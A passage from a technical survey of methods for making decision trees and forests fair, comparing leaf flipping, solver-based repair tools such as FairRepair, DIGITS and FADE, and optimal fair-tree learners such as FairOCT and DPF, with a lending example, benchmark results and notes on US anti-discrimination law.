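| COMPAS | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.64 |
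| COMPAS | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.64 |

On Adult, both strategies nearly closed the gap but lost four percentage points of accuracy. With the limit on the gap set at 0.15, they reduced it to 0.12 and 0.11 without losing any accuracy. Limiting the loss of accuracy also worked well. When Abebe and colleagues allowed a loss of one percentage point, leaf-based flipping cut the gap to 0.08.

On COMPAS, tree-based flipping with the strictest limit reduced accuracy to 0.44, which is worse than random guessing. Leaf-based flipping kept an accuracy of 0.64 but did not meet the limit. On Bank Marketing, tree-based flipping performed better than leaf-based flipping.

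Abebe and colleagues compared their program, EiFFFeL, with two other methods. The first builds a forest only from trees that are already fair enough, and it usually did worse than EiFFFeL. Its best gap on Adult was 0.02, with an accuracy of 0.78. The second adjusts a finished forest's outputs by group to achieve equalized odds. On Bank Marketing it reached a gap of 0.04 with no loss of accuracy, while both EiFFFeL strategies lost at least three points of accuracy to reach about the same gap. This contradicts Abebe and colleagues' description of the second method's results as always worse. Unlike leaf flipping, however, the second method requires each new client's age group.

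Abebe and colleagues also repeated the tests on forests grown with the sum of the two scores from 2010, which made the results worse on average. For example, with a limit of 0.01 on Adult, tree-based flipping stopped at a gap of 0.05 and an accuracy of 0.79. They suggest that ordinary trees are more varied, which gives the program more to choose from.

### How much work it takes

For a single tree, the program reads the records only once, sending each one down its path and updating the counts at the leaf it reaches. This takes time proportional to the number of records times the depth of the tree. The remaining steps use only the counts. Scoring the leaves takes time proportional to their number, L, and sorting them takes time proportional to L log L. Choosing the flips for a tree with 500 leaves therefore takes the same time whether the counts come from a thousand records or ten million.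 The bank can also try dozens of fairness limits without going back to the data.

However, larger datasets tend to produce larger trees. Judging by Zhang and colleagues' census trees, the number of leaves may grow about as fast as the number of records unless the bank caps the tree's size. Even then, a computer can sort a few thousand leaves in a fraction of a second.

Repairing a forest requires the records throughout, because the program has to recount the votes after each flip. It can save time by storing each record's current vote count and updating the counts only for records at the flipped leaf. Each record sits at one leaf in each tree, so flipping every leaf in the forest once would take one update per record per tree. Abebe and colleagues do not report running times.

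### Where the method breaks down

The formula for parity gained compares two groups. Three ethnic groups have three gaps between pairs, and a flip that narrows one can widen another, so a leaf no longer has a single gain to rank it by. For COMPAS, Abebe and colleagues merged everyone who was not African-American into one group, and they leave multiple protected attributes to future work. Kamiran and colleagues warn that removing discrimination by sex from the training data may introduce discrimination by age, and the leaf scores would not prevent flips from doing the same.

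In a tree with few leaves, every flip makes a large change, so the last one can push the gap past zero. Qafari and van der Aalst caution that the repaired tree may then discriminate against the group it used to favour.

Zahid and colleagues object to working with whole leaves for a different reason. Suppose a leaf holds equal shares of the bank's men and women, and all the men are labeled "approve" and all the women "reject". Its parity gain is zero, although similar men and women were treated in opposite ways. A gain of zero is correct for the tree's own decisions, since everyone at the leaf gets the same answer, but it doesn't reflect the bias in the records. Zahid and colleagues therefore relabel individual records at such leaves until men and women there have equal approval rates, then train a new classifier. With logistic regression, this cut the gap on Adult from 0.18 to 0.07 and lowered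 accuracy from 0.86 to 0.83. On COMPAS, the gap fell from 0.17 to zero and accuracy from 0.67 to 0.65.

A tree with too many leaves has the opposite problem, because each count covers only a few people. One leaf that Qafari and van der Aalst's program flipped held nine cases, all of them late and all the responsibility of overloaded employees. If the bank had a rejecting leaf with nine women and no men, the estimated gain from flipping it would be 9/400 = 0.0225. But if the next nine applicants to reach that leaf were four women and five men, the gain would be only 0.0017.

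This may be one reason EiFFFeL sometimes missed its limits, since it checks the gap on training records and the results come from separate test records. It may also have run out of useful leaves to flip. Counting with validation records, which were not used to grow the tree, gives less biased estimates, though some small leaves may then have no records.

Even accurate counts go out of date. This problem is especially hard for fairness-aware trees that keep learning from a stream of new records. *FAHT* (2019) notes that the leaves themselves may change as the population does, so a leaf whose decision was flipped last year may not exist in this year's tree.

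## Editing trees and forests with a constraint solver

Ranking leaves by ratio is fast, but it can flip more leaves than necessary, and each flip changes the outcome for both men and women. FairRepair, a tool Zhang and colleagues built in 2020, gives men and women separate decisions on each path. A constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a list of conditions or proves that none exist, chooses which decisions to flip. On the records used for the repair, the result is guaranteed to meet the fairness limit and to change at most a chosen multiple of the fewest decisions possible.

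### Splitting the paths by group

FairRepair first lists every path in the trained tree and divides it by protected group. A path with no condition on sex becomes two pieces, one for women and one for men, which start with the same decision. A path that already applies only to women stays whole. As with whole paths, flipping one piece affects nobody outside it. FairRepair then counts the records in each piece. Here is a small tree for the bank:

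| Leaf | Decision | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approve | 150 | 50 |
| 2 | Approve | 90 | 30 |
| 3 | Reject | 60 | 30 |
| 4 | Reject | 40 | 40 |
| 5 | Reject | 120 | 110 |
| 6 | Reject | 140 | 140 |

As before, the bank approves 240 of 600 men and 80 of 400 women. The six leaves make twelve pieces.

This method works for any number of groups, unlike the leaf scores from 2010. With several protected attributes, each combination of values is a group, so the two sexes and five races in the Adult dataset make ten groups.

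### The least possible decision change

Before it looks at individual paths, FairRepair calculates how little the approval rates would have to move. Write x for a group's new approval rate. If the bank requires a ratio of at least 0.8, the calculation is to

minimise 0.6 · |x(men) − 0.40| + 0.4 · |x(women) − 0.20|

subject to x(women) ≥ 0.8 · x(men) and x(men) ≥ 0.8 · x(women), with both rates between 0 and 1

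The weights 0.6 and 0.4 are the groups' shares of all applicants. The problem is a linear programme, which standard software solves almost instantly even with many groups.

Approving 48 more women is enough, as before, while turning down men instead would take 90 changes. Combining the two can't bring the total below 48, because turning down one more man lowers the approval rate that women have to reach by 0.8/600, which saves only 0.53 of an approval.

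The answer depends on the group sizes. If women outnumbered men by more than five to four, turning men down would change fewer decisions than approving women, so the programme would do that instead.

The calculation also doesn't limit the number of loans, and the 48 extra approvals raise the total from 320 to 368. A bank that couldn't afford the extra loans could require that approvals stay at or below 320. The repair with the fewest changes would then need 63, turning down 32 men and approving 31 women.

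A real tree may not be able to reach the minimum of 48, because people on the same path share a decision and their outcomes change together. The linear programme also does not count changes that cancel out within a group.

### Choosing the flips

FairRepair next turns the problem over to a MaxSMT solver. SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories, and an SMT solver handles true-or-false variables together with arithmetic. The "Max" version also accepts preferences, as MaxSAT does. Each piece i has a variable Xᵢ for its new decision, a known original decision Iᵢ and a number of records nᵢ. The solver must satisfy two conditions:

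- For every pair of groups, the ratio of approval rates is at least 0.8.
- The total nᵢ over all pieces with Xᵢ ≠ Iᵢ is at most α × 48.

The user chooses α, which can be any number above 1. Each piece has a preference that Xᵢ = Iᵢ, and the solver satisfies as many of these preferences as it can. It therefore flips as few pieces as possible, counting a piece with 140 people the same as a piece with three.

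With α = 1.5, the bank may change up to 72 decisions. The solver can approve the 30 women at leaf 3 and the 40 women at leaf 4. These 70 changes raise the women's approval rate to 150/400 = 0.375 and the ratio to 0.94.

With α = 1.2, the bank may change only 57 decisions. Approving the women at leaf 4 brings the ratio to 0.75, and any further flip would exceed the limit, so the solver reports that there is no solution.

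### When flipping is not enough

FairRepair then splits a path in two by adding a condition on an attribute. If the attribute has unordered values, such as occupations, the solver divides them into those to approve and those to reject. If the attribute is a number, the solver chooses from thresholds at the values that occur among the records on the path, and may use at most one per path. It picks the split that improves fairness the most.

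Suppose 12 of the 30 women at leaf 3 have savings. The bank can approve those 12 and the 40 women at leaf 4, which changes 52 decisions and brings the ratio to 0.825, within the limit for α = 1.2.

Splitting can continue only until all the records on each path have identical attributes. If there is still no solution, FairRepair repeatedly multiplies the limit on changes by α until the solver succeeds. It will eventually succeed because approving everyone gives a ratio of 1.

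In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on single trees, no run needed a split. Their trees were far larger than the bank's, and a set of about the right size is easy to find among thousands of small pieces.

### Extending the method to forests

In a forest, a person's outcome depends on the path they follow in each tree. Thirty trees with 6,000 paths each have up to 6,000³⁰ combinations of paths, a number with 114 digits. FairRepair keeps only the combinations that at least one record follows, so it never keeps more combinations than there are records. People in the same protected group who follow the same path in every tree form a block and always receive the same votes.

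The solver first looks for a repair that flips existing paths. It has one variable for each path in each tree and uses these variables to work out each block's majority vote. If it finds no solution, FairRepair gives each block its own variable, as if the block were a leaf in a single tree. To reverse a block's outcome, FairRepair randomly picks just enough trees and adds a path to each that applies only to that block. If this fails too, FairRepair splits the blocks.

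Repairing forests did require adding paths. In a forest with an average of about 30,000 paths per tree, the repair raised that average by fewer than 1,400, or less than 5%.

Ignoring the combinations of paths that no record follows keeps the problem manageable, but it leaves future applicants less protected. When the solver flips an existing path, it also changes votes for these combinations, and no condition restricts the outcome for them. A new path made for one block may apply to a single record and hardly any future applicants, because few people are likely to share all 30 paths in a forest of large trees.

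### Why the repair stays close to the optimum

Zhang and colleagues prove that the decision change of the repair FairRepair finds is at most α times that of the best possible repair.

If the solver succeeds before FairRepair relaxes the limit, then R ≤ α · OPT. The second condition ensures that R ≤ α · L, and L ≤ OPT because no repair can change fewer than L decisions. Adding conditions to paths doesn't affect this argument, because the new pieces keep the old decisions and L stays the same.

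Otherwise, every path has already been split as far as the data allow, so the solver can choose any set of decisions that gives identical records the same outcome. Let B be the last limit that failed. Every fair set of decisions changes more than B decisions, so OPT > B. The next limit, α · B, succeeded, so R ≤ α · B < α · OPT.

For the bank with α = 1.2, suppose a limit of 57.6 changes fails even after all the splitting. Then the best repair must change at least 58 decisions. The next limit is 69.1, so FairRepair changes at most 69, which is less than 1.2 × 58 = 69.6.

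The proof requires a complete solver, meaning one that reports "no solution" only when none exists. If the solver runs out of time or memory, it gives no answer and the proof fails.

It also requires the records to represent the population perfectly, because the approval rates and the decision change both come from counting records. A repair that barely reaches a ratio of 0.8 on the bank's 1,000 records will fall below 0.8 on roughly half of new samples of that size, even if the population stays the same.

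### Results on Adult and German Credit

Zhang and colleagues tested three choices of protected attribute on each dataset. The lowest ratio between any two groups' approval rates shows how unequal the starting point was:

| Dataset | Protected attribute | Groups | Lowest ratio before repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Sex | 2 | 0.36 |
| Adult | Race | 5 | 0.43 |
| Adult | Sex and race | 10 | 0.17 |
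| German Credit | Sex and marital status | 4 | 0.74 |
| German Credit | Foreign worker | 2 | 0.45 |
| German Credit | All of these | 8 | 0.12 |

They combined these with six required ratios, six values of α from 1.05 to 2, and five random seeds, for a total of 540 runs per dataset for each type of model. The repaired trees and forests always met the required ratio, which confirms that the software works as designed. This isn't evidence about new applicants, because the required ratio is a strict condition on the same data. FairRepair also leaves out groups with fewer than ten records, so it doesn't protect the smallest minorities.

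The trees trained on Adult originally predicted a high income for 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women. After repair with sex as the protected attribute and a required ratio of 0.95, the rates were 30.9% and 29.3%. As in the bank example, nearly all the changes were favourable decisions for women.

The decision change also stayed within its limit. When Zhang and colleagues lowered α for forests on Adult, with ten groups by sex and race and a required ratio of 0.8, the decision change fell from 10% to 5%. The solver seems to have used most of the change it was allowed, probably because its preferences count paths rather than people. An owner who wants to keep as many decisions as possible should therefore set α close to 1, especially since α had little effect on running time.

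The solver, like statistical parity, ignores who would repay. Zhang and colleagues show how to write equal opportunity as a solver condition instead, but report no experiments with it.

### Repairing for a population instead of a dataset

*Repairing Decision-Making Programs Under Uncertainty* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and Drews, 2017) describes an earlier tool, DIGITS. The user must supply a probability distribution of attributes across the whole population of applicants, and a program in which only certain numbers may change. DIGITS looks for new numbers that make the program fair and change as few decisions as possible.

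The paper's example is a rule that hires applicants from universities ranked 1 to 10. University ranks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, centred on 10 for the majority and 15 for the minority. The rule hires minority applicants, who make up a tenth of the pool, at less than 0.8 times the majority's rate. The best repair shown extends the range to 0 to 15, which changes about 20% of decisions.

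The example also shows how hard it is to describe a population. This bell curve gives about 18% of majority applicants a university rank of less than 1, which is impossible.

DIGITS samples imaginary applicants from the distribution and considers every way of labelling them "hire" or "reject". For each labelling, an SMT solver searches for numbers that make the program produce those labels. A second tool calculates each resulting program's approval ratio and decision change over the whole population. DIGITS returns the fair program with the smallest decision change.

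A sample of 50 applicants can be labelled in 2⁵⁰ ways, about a thousand trillion, but two shortcuts make the search feasible. First, DIGITS adds applicants one at a time. Each program it has already found gives the new applicant one of the two labels, so it only needs a new search for the other label. Second, when the solver proves that a few labels conflict, DIGITS skips every labelling that contains them. For one tree and a sample of 50, DIGITS examined about 53,000 full or partial labellings and called the solver for about 3,000 of them.

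Albarghouthi and colleagues prove that, with a large enough sample, DIGITS comes close to any fair program that would stay fair after small changes. To find a program whose decisions differ from that one's for at most a share ε of people, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to draw

n ≥ (1/ε) · (4 log₂(2/δ) + 8k log₂(13/ε))

applicants. Here k is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of applicants that the adjustable program can label in every possible way. Even with k = 1, setting ε and δ to 0.05 requires about 1,700 applicants. In ten-minute runs on three decision trees, DIGITS reached samples of only 50, 79 and 91, so the theorem promises little about those repairs.

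Each of the three trees used at most three attributes to predict income from a version of the Adult data. With a required ratio of 0.85, the repairs changed 9.8%, 14% and 3% of decisions. Zhang and colleagues compare the 9.8% with their own result on Adult, where FairRepair changed 6.2% of decisions to meet a stricter ratio of 0.9 and took half the time.

The FairRepair paper describes its results and those of DIGITS as "not directly comparable", and the two setups differ greatly. FairRepair's trees used at least ten attributes and had about 10,000 leaves. FairRepair could set separate decisions for men and women, while DIGITS could only adjust numbers. The comparison also leaves out the tree for which DIGITS changed only 3% of decisions. It therefore doesn't show which method needs fewer changes on the same classifier.

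*Efficient Synthesis with Probabilistic Constraints* (2019) presents an improved version of DIGITS. The new version reached larger samples than the original on all 18 of the original test problems (the three trees and 15 variants of linear classifiers) and found better repairs on 10 of them.

### Changing the conditions as well as the leaves

FairRepair can add conditions to a tree but never alters or removes existing ones. *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees* (Jo, Aghaei and colleagues, 2023) describes a method by Kanamori and Arimura that can edit them. *Studies on Explainable Machine Learning Based on Integer Linear Optimization* (Kanamori, 2022) presents this method in full as FADE (Fairness-Aware Decision tree Editing). FADE can delete a node, replace its condition or change the decision at a leaf.

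Kanamori's example is a tree that predicts loan defaults from the German Credit dataset. Its training data contained nobody under 25, and the approval gap between younger and older people was 0.147. Retraining with a fairness-aware algorithm changed the contents of four of the seven nodes and the outcome for 26% of people. FADE changed only the condition on loan length, which changed the outcome for 15% of people. Both methods reduced the gap to 0.021 or less.

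The user chooses what FADE should keep to a minimum: the decision change or the number of edited nodes. A mixed-integer solver, which handles linear conditions on a mixture of whole and fractional numbers, then finds the edits. The fairness condition, written here for men and women, is

|Σₗ yₗ Σₙ cₙ φₗₙ| ≤ θ

where θ is the largest gap allowed. The variable yₗ is 1 if leaf l approves, and φₗₙ is 1 if record n reaches leaf l. The constant cₙ is 1 divided by the number of women if record n belongs to a woman, and −1 divided by the number of men otherwise. Adding up cₙ over everyone who gets approval gives the difference between the two approval rates.

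FairRepair counts the records that reach each leaf. In FADE, a new branching condition sends records to different leaves, so every φₗₙ, which indicates whether record n reaches leaf l, is unknown. A tree with 16 leaves and 1,000 records has 16,000 of these unknowns. Multiplying yₗ by φₗₙ also makes the constraint non-linear, so Kanamori replaces each leaf's total with an extra variable and inequalities that force it to the right value. Another constraint limits how much the error rate may rise.

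Kanamori tested FADE on trees with at most four levels of conditions. To make the original trees unfair, Kanamori trained them only on people aged 25 and over in German Credit, and only on people who are not African-American in COMPAS. Kanamori then compared FADE's trees with new trees trained by the 2010 method of Kamiran and colleagues. The limit on the gap was 0.01 for German Credit and 0.10 for COMPAS.

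| Dataset | Method | Node edits | Decisions changed | Gap on training records | Gap on new records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | New tree | 16.2 | 25.1% | 0.006 | 0.082 |
| German Credit | FADE, fewest decisions | 4.9 | 9.1% | 0.004 | 0.095 |
| German Credit | FADE, fewest edits | 1.0 | 17.2% | 0.004 | 0.066 |
| COMPAS | New tree | 15.1 | 32.5% | 0.068 | 0.079 |
| COMPAS | FADE, fewest decisions | 8.2 | 20.4% | 0.092 | 0.095 |
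| COMPAS | FADE, fewest edits | 1.7 | 26.8% | 0.076 | 0.072 |

Both versions of FADE kept more of the original decisions than the new trees did, but even a small repair can affect many people. On German Credit, the version that made one edit changed 17.2% of decisions, nearly twice as many as the version that made five. Replacing a condition near the top of a tree can send a large share of applicants down a different path.

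The German Credit repairs met the limit on the training records but missed it by a wide margin on new ones. Each test set had only 100 people, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

Kanamori set a time limit of five hours. The version that minimises edits averaged about three minutes on German Credit and 80 minutes on COMPAS. The version that minimises decision change never finished within the limit on either dataset, so its figures of 9.1% and 20.4% come from the best repairs it had found by then, and better ones may exist. FairRepair's problem is easier because the linear programme supplies a minimum in advance and the solver may stop at any repair within a factor of α of that minimum.

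### Different decisions for identical applicants

The main objection to FairRepair is that the repaired tree can split on an applicant's sex. When the bank approves the 40 women at leaf 4, it still rejects the 40 men there, including any whose other attributes are the same as a woman's.

Zhang and colleagues defend the practice with an example. Suppose that 80% of men have one level of education, 80% of women have another, and a lender decides by education alone. The lender can equalise the approval rates only by approving everybody or nobody. With separate rules for men and women, it could approve the same share of each group without going to either extreme.

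Their appendix also offers a condition that limits different treatment. Let D be a set of records that are identical except for the protected attribute, |D| its size and N the total number of records. The condition is

(1/N) · Σ |D| ≤ c

where the sum covers only the sets whose members receive different decisions. With c = 0, any two matching records must get the same decision. Zhang and colleagues present this as an alternative to equal approval rates, but a solver could impose both.

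The condition protects only people who have a counterpart in the data. In a dataset with many detailed attributes, most women may have no exact male match, so the tree could still treat a future matching man and woman differently. A stricter rule requires the men's and women's pieces of every path to have the same decision. Under this rule, if the original tree has no condition on sex, the repaired tree has none either.

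This rule can require many more changes. In the bank's six-leaf tree, the smallest repair with separate decisions and no new conditions changes 70 outcomes. With shared decisions, the minimum is 280. The bank could approve everyone at leaf 6, which would nearly double its lending, or approve everyone at leaf 4 and reject everyone at leaf 1. Adding conditions would reduce the number of changes, but only if they separated men from women to some extent. If every new approval for a woman came with one for a man, the bank would have to approve 103 more of each to reach a ratio of 0.8, making 206 changes instead of 48. Zhang and colleagues did not measure on real data how many extra changes the rule requires.

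FADE keeps the protected attribute out of the tree's inputs, and DIGITS can't introduce it into a program that doesn't already use it. Both treat applicants with identical inputs alike, but a new condition can still act as a proxy for the protected attribute. In one of Kanamori's repairs for age on German Credit, the solver replaced a condition on the person's current account with one on whether they rent their home. If younger people rent more often, the new tree may partly be sorting applicants by age.

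*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a repair method called PROF. It bounds the network's output for everyone who differs from a given person only in protected attributes, then uses a mixed-integer solver to adjust the last layer until all of them get the same decision. The guarantee covers only the people chosen for the repair, but across whole datasets PROF removed an average of 95.93% of the unequal treatment, compared with 71.44% for the best competing method.

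### What US law allows

American lawyers distinguish disparate treatment (treating people differently because of their group) from disparate impact (harm to one group from a rule that looks neutral). *Learning Optimal and Fair Decision Trees* (2019) says automated decisions can discriminate in either way. Repairing a tree by adding a condition on sex uses disparate treatment to reduce disparate impact.

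The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids creditors to discriminate against applicants because of sex, race, religion and several other characteristics. A tree that approves a woman and rejects an otherwise identical man would be hard to defend under it. The law makes an exception for special purpose credit programs, which lenders can set up for disadvantaged groups. But in April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule that, according to a summary by the law firm Steptoe (*CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*), prohibits or restricts targeting these programs by characteristics such as race, sex or religion.

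The same rule removes the "effects test", the basis for holding a lender liable for disparate impact. It took effect on July 21, 2026, according to another law firm's summary, Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). A lender whose tree ignores sex but approves far fewer women therefore now has less legal reason to repair it, and more reason to avoid a repair that uses sex.

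The position may change again. Greenberg Traurig writes in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) that it is unclear whether the courts will accept the Bureau's reading of the law. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, reports in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026) that a lawsuit in federal court in the District of Columbia seeks to overturn the rule.

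In hiring, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act has since 1991 forbidden employers to use different cutoff scores on employment tests, or otherwise alter the results, on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. If a screening classifier counts as such a test, an employer could not lawfully use a tree with separate decisions for men and women. Yet American employment guidelines inspired the ratio of 0.8 that these repairs aim for, as Albarghouthi and colleagues note.

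## Learning a new fair tree instead of repairing the old one

Instead of repairing its tree, the bank could discard it and train a new one under a fairness requirement. The training program can then choose every condition in the tree as well as every decision, so the new tree can be more accurate than a repaired tree of the same size. A repair is therefore worthwhile only if it has some other advantage, such as running faster, handling a larger tree or changing fewer decisions.

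### Choosing fairer conditions one at a time

The cheapest approach keeps the ordinary algorithm, which adds one condition at a time, and changes how it scores the candidates. Raff, Sylvester and Mills (2018), in *Fair Forests*, use this score:

score = gain for the label − gain for the protected attribute

Each gain, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the drop in the Gini index when the condition splits the records. Suppose splitting by income gains 0.20 for the label and 0.15 for sex, while splitting by savings gains 0.10 for the label and 0.01 for sex. Subtracting the gain for sex from the gain for the label gives income a score of 0.05 and savings a score of 0.09, so the program splits by savings.

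Raff and colleagues describe their method as the first for growing fair trees, but Kamiran and colleagues had tried much the same subtraction in 2010 and found that it hardly reduced discrimination. The 2018 forests reached a gap of zero, with an accuracy of 70.0% on German Credit and 75.3% on Adult. But 70% of the people in German Credit are good risks and about 75% of those in Adult are low earners, so giving everybody the same answer would be about as accurate. The forests probably did almost exactly that, since their accuracy on German Credit was the same whichever attribute the researchers chose to protect. An ordinary forest had an accuracy of 85.0% on Adult, with a gap of 0.30.

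The score also has no setting for how much unfairness to allow, so the bank could not set a limit of 0.05 on the gap. Because the program scores each condition separately, it can't account for gaps in different branches that cancel out.

### Solving for the whole tree at once

A mixed-integer solver can choose all the conditions and decisions together. In FairOCT, the method of Jo and colleagues, each record flows from the top of the tree to a decision. The user sets the maximum depth, and every attribute is a yes-or-no question. In slightly simplified notation, these variables are all 0 or 1:

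- bₙf is 1 if node n tests attribute f.
- pₙ is 1 if node n is a leaf.
- wₙₖ is 1 if node n gives decision k.
- zᵢₙ is 1 if record i reaches node n.
- uᵢₙₖ is 1 if record i receives decision k at node n.

The solver maximises the number of records whose decision matches their label, subject to these constraints:

- Each node above the bottom level tests one attribute, is a leaf, or lies below a leaf and stays unused. Each node at the bottom is a leaf or stays unused.
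- Each leaf gives one decision: Σₖ wₙₖ = pₙ.
- Every record starts at the top, and at each node it reaches it goes left, goes right or receives a decision: zᵢₙ = zᵢ,left + zᵢ,right + Σₖ uᵢₙₖ.
- A record goes left only if the node tests an attribute for which its answer is no, and right only if the answer is yes.
- A record receives only the decision that the leaf gives: uᵢₙₖ ≤ wₙₖ.
- The approval gap is within the limit θ: |Σ uᵢₙ₁ / W − Σ uᵢₙ₁ / M| ≤ θ, where the first sum covers the W women, the second covers the M men, and k = 1 means approval.

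(The published version lets the solver leave a record out of the flow altogether. It could then omit wrongly approved men from the fairness count, so every record has to start at the top.)

As in FADE, the solver needs separate variables for each record because the conditions aren't fixed in advance. A tree of depth d has up to 2ᵈ⁺¹ − 1 nodes. Each record needs three variables per node, one for whether the record reaches it and two for the possible decisions, so N records need up to 3N(2ᵈ⁺¹ − 1). At depth 3 that is 45 per record, or 45,000 for the bank's 1,000 records, and each further level roughly doubles the number. With 20 attributes and seven branching nodes, choosing the conditions adds only 140 variables.

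For their full Adult training set of 22,621 records, Jo and colleagues would have needed about a million variables at depth 3. They trained on 2,700 records instead. With four 2.4 GHz processors and a limit of three hours (10,800 seconds), the average times in seconds were:

| Method | Depth | COMPAS | Adult | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairOCT | 1 | 145 | 93 | 27 |
| FairOCT | 2 | 3,015 | 8,371 | 6,645 |
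| FairOCT | 3 | 10,798 | 10,800 | 10,800 |
| Mixed-integer method from 2019 | 1 | 2,211 | 9,516 | 612 |
| Mixed-integer method from 2019 | 2 and 3 | 10,800 | 10,800 | 10,800 |
| Leaf relabelling from 2010 | 2 and 3 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.2 |

At depth 3, FairOCT almost always ran out of time, so those trees may not be the best possible. German Credit has less than a sixth as many records as COMPAS, but at depth 2 FairOCT took more than twice as long on it, probably because it has more attributes.

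The 2019 method in the table comes from *Learning Optimal and Fair Decision Trees for Non-Discriminative Decision-Making* (Aghaei, Azizi and Vayanos, 2019). It minimises the error rate plus λ times a measure of unfairness, so the user has to try several values of λ to reach a particular limit on unfairness. The researchers' tests penalised different treatment of similar people and used 1,000 to 5,000 records at a time, with a time limit of five hours. Average times on three datasets were between 4.4 and 5.1 hours, compared with 5 to 66 seconds for the 2010 method, and the gain in accuracy was slight. Aghaei and colleagues argue that training is usually not urgent in socially sensitive settings, while predictions, which are urgent, take only milliseconds. They also found that the solver usually reached a nearly optimal tree early. An owner who doesn't need proof that no better tree exists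 could therefore stop much sooner.

FairOCT improved more on the older method, leaf relabelling. With the same depth and limit on the gap, its trees were 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points more accurate on new records than trees from three versions of relabelling.

### Looking a few levels ahead

A compromise is to run the solver separately at each node. The solver finds the best small subtree for the records there, perhaps two levels deep, and the program keeps only the top condition. It then does the same for each branch. This is the ordinary greedy algorithm if the subtree is one level deep, and the full problem if it is as deep as the whole tree. If a node has too many records, the solver can use a random sample, but the program still sends every record down the tree. In tests in 2022, this approach took less than an hour on Adult and two other large datasets, while solving for the whole tree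 at once took more than three hours on each.

The resulting tree is not necessarily the best one, and fairness at each node doesn't guarantee fairness overall. Approval rates for men and women can be similar within every branch but still differ in total, as in the Berkeley admissions data, because more men than women end up in the branches with high approval rates.

### Building the tree from solved subtrees

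Dynamic programming solves a large problem by combining the solutions to smaller ones. If accuracy is the only goal, the smallest number of errors E for a set of records D and a tree of depth d is

E(D, d) = the minimum over attributes f of E(D with f, d − 1) + E(D without f, d − 1)

The program can solve the two branches separately. It can also store the answers for reuse, since testing income and then savings leads to the same sets of records as testing savings and then income. With a limit on the approval gap, the program can no longer solve the branches separately, because a subtree that favours men may be the best choice if another branch favours women.

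DPF, a program from 2022 by van der Linden, de Weerdt and Demirović, in *Fair and Optimal Decision Trees*, overcomes this by keeping several candidates for each subtree. For each candidate it records the number of errors and the contribution to the gap. It also calculates the smallest and largest gap that the rest of the tree could add. Suppose that for the bank these bounds are −0.05 and 0.10, where a positive gap favours men:

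| Subtree | Errors | Gap it contributes | Possible final gap | Size of final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0.02 | −0.03 to 0.12 | 0 to 0.12 |
| B | 45 | 0.30 | 0.25 to 0.40 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| C | 45 | −0.04 | −0.09 to 0.06 | 0 to 0.09 |

The program can discard B, because A makes fewer errors and A's largest possible gap is smaller than B's smallest. It has to keep C, which makes more errors than A but may balance the rest of the tree better. If the bank's limit is 0.05, the program can discard B without comparing it to anything.

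With a gap limit of 0.01 and a single 2.6 GHz processor thread, DPF took these times:

| Dataset | Records | Yes-or-no attributes | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 6,172 | 9 | under 1 s | under 1 s | 9 s |
| Adult | 45,222 | 17 | under 1 s | under 1 s | 1,012 s |
| German Credit | 1,000 | 69 | under 1 s | 2 s | 741 s |
| Dutch census | 60,420 | 58 | under 1 s | 5 s | over 1 hour |
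| KDD census (American) | 284,556 | 117 | under 1 s | 32 s | over 1 hour |

FairOCT failed to finish even a depth-2 tree within an hour on the first four of these datasets, and it ran out of memory on the fifth.

DPF's running time hardly rose with the number of records once a dataset passed a certain size, so its growth exponent for records was close to zero. The running time depends mainly on how many different partial trees the program must combine, and this number grows exponentially with the number of attributes. With F attributes, there are up to F^(2ᵈ − 1) · 2^(2ᵈ) trees of depth d. For Adult's 17 attributes, that is about 10¹¹ trees at depth 3 and 2 × 10²³ at depth 4.

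Those 17 attributes are a coarse summary of the original data. If the bank replaced one question about age with ten, it would add nine attributes and slow the program down considerably. A tree that is optimal for this summary may not be optimal for the full data.

DPF can also list every tree that offers the best accuracy for its gap. For COMPAS at depth 2, it found all 29 such trees in 0.12 seconds. The bank could then see how much accuracy it would lose with each reduction in the gap before it chose a limit.

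In 2023, van der Linden and colleagues expressed the gap using two totals. One adds the share of men approved to the share of women rejected, and the other adds the share of men rejected to the share of women approved. For the bank's existing tree, these are 0.40 + 0.80 = 1.20 and 0.60 + 0.20 = 0.80. The gap is at most 0.05 exactly when neither total exceeds 1.05. Each leaf can only raise the totals, so their program, STreeD, can drop any subtree that already exceeds the limit, whatever the rest of the tree looks like. STreeD was a little slower than DPF but orders of magnitude faster than both mixed-integer methods. It can also enforce equal opportunity.

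### New small trees against repaired ones

The most direct comparison is by van der Linden, de Weerdt and Demirović (2022), in *Supplementary Material for Fair and Optimal Decision Trees*. They set DPF against massaging followed by retraining, and against leaf relabelling. All the trees had a maximum depth of 3, and DPF and leaf relabelling had to keep the gap on the training records within five percentage points. These are the average accuracies on new records, with the gap in brackets:

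| Dataset | New tree (DPF) | Massaging | Leaf relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 80.4% (5.1) | 75.2% (0.0) | 78.0% (1.9) |
| COMPAS | 59.1% (4.6) | 61.4% (9.8) | 55.6% (1.1) |
| Dutch census | 77.4% (5.0) | 76.0% (9.9) | 68.2% (0.6) |
| German Credit | 70.3% (2.1) | 69.8% (0.7) | 70.3% (0.9) |

Among the methods that kept the gap within five points on new records, DPF was significantly more accurate on seven of the twelve datasets in the full test. But the depth limit puts the repairs at a disadvantage. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight leaves, so relabelling can easily cut the gap more than necessary. On the Dutch census it cut the gap to 0.6 points when 5 would have been enough, which probably explains some of its lost accuracy. The massaged tree for Adult seems to have predicted a low income for everyone.

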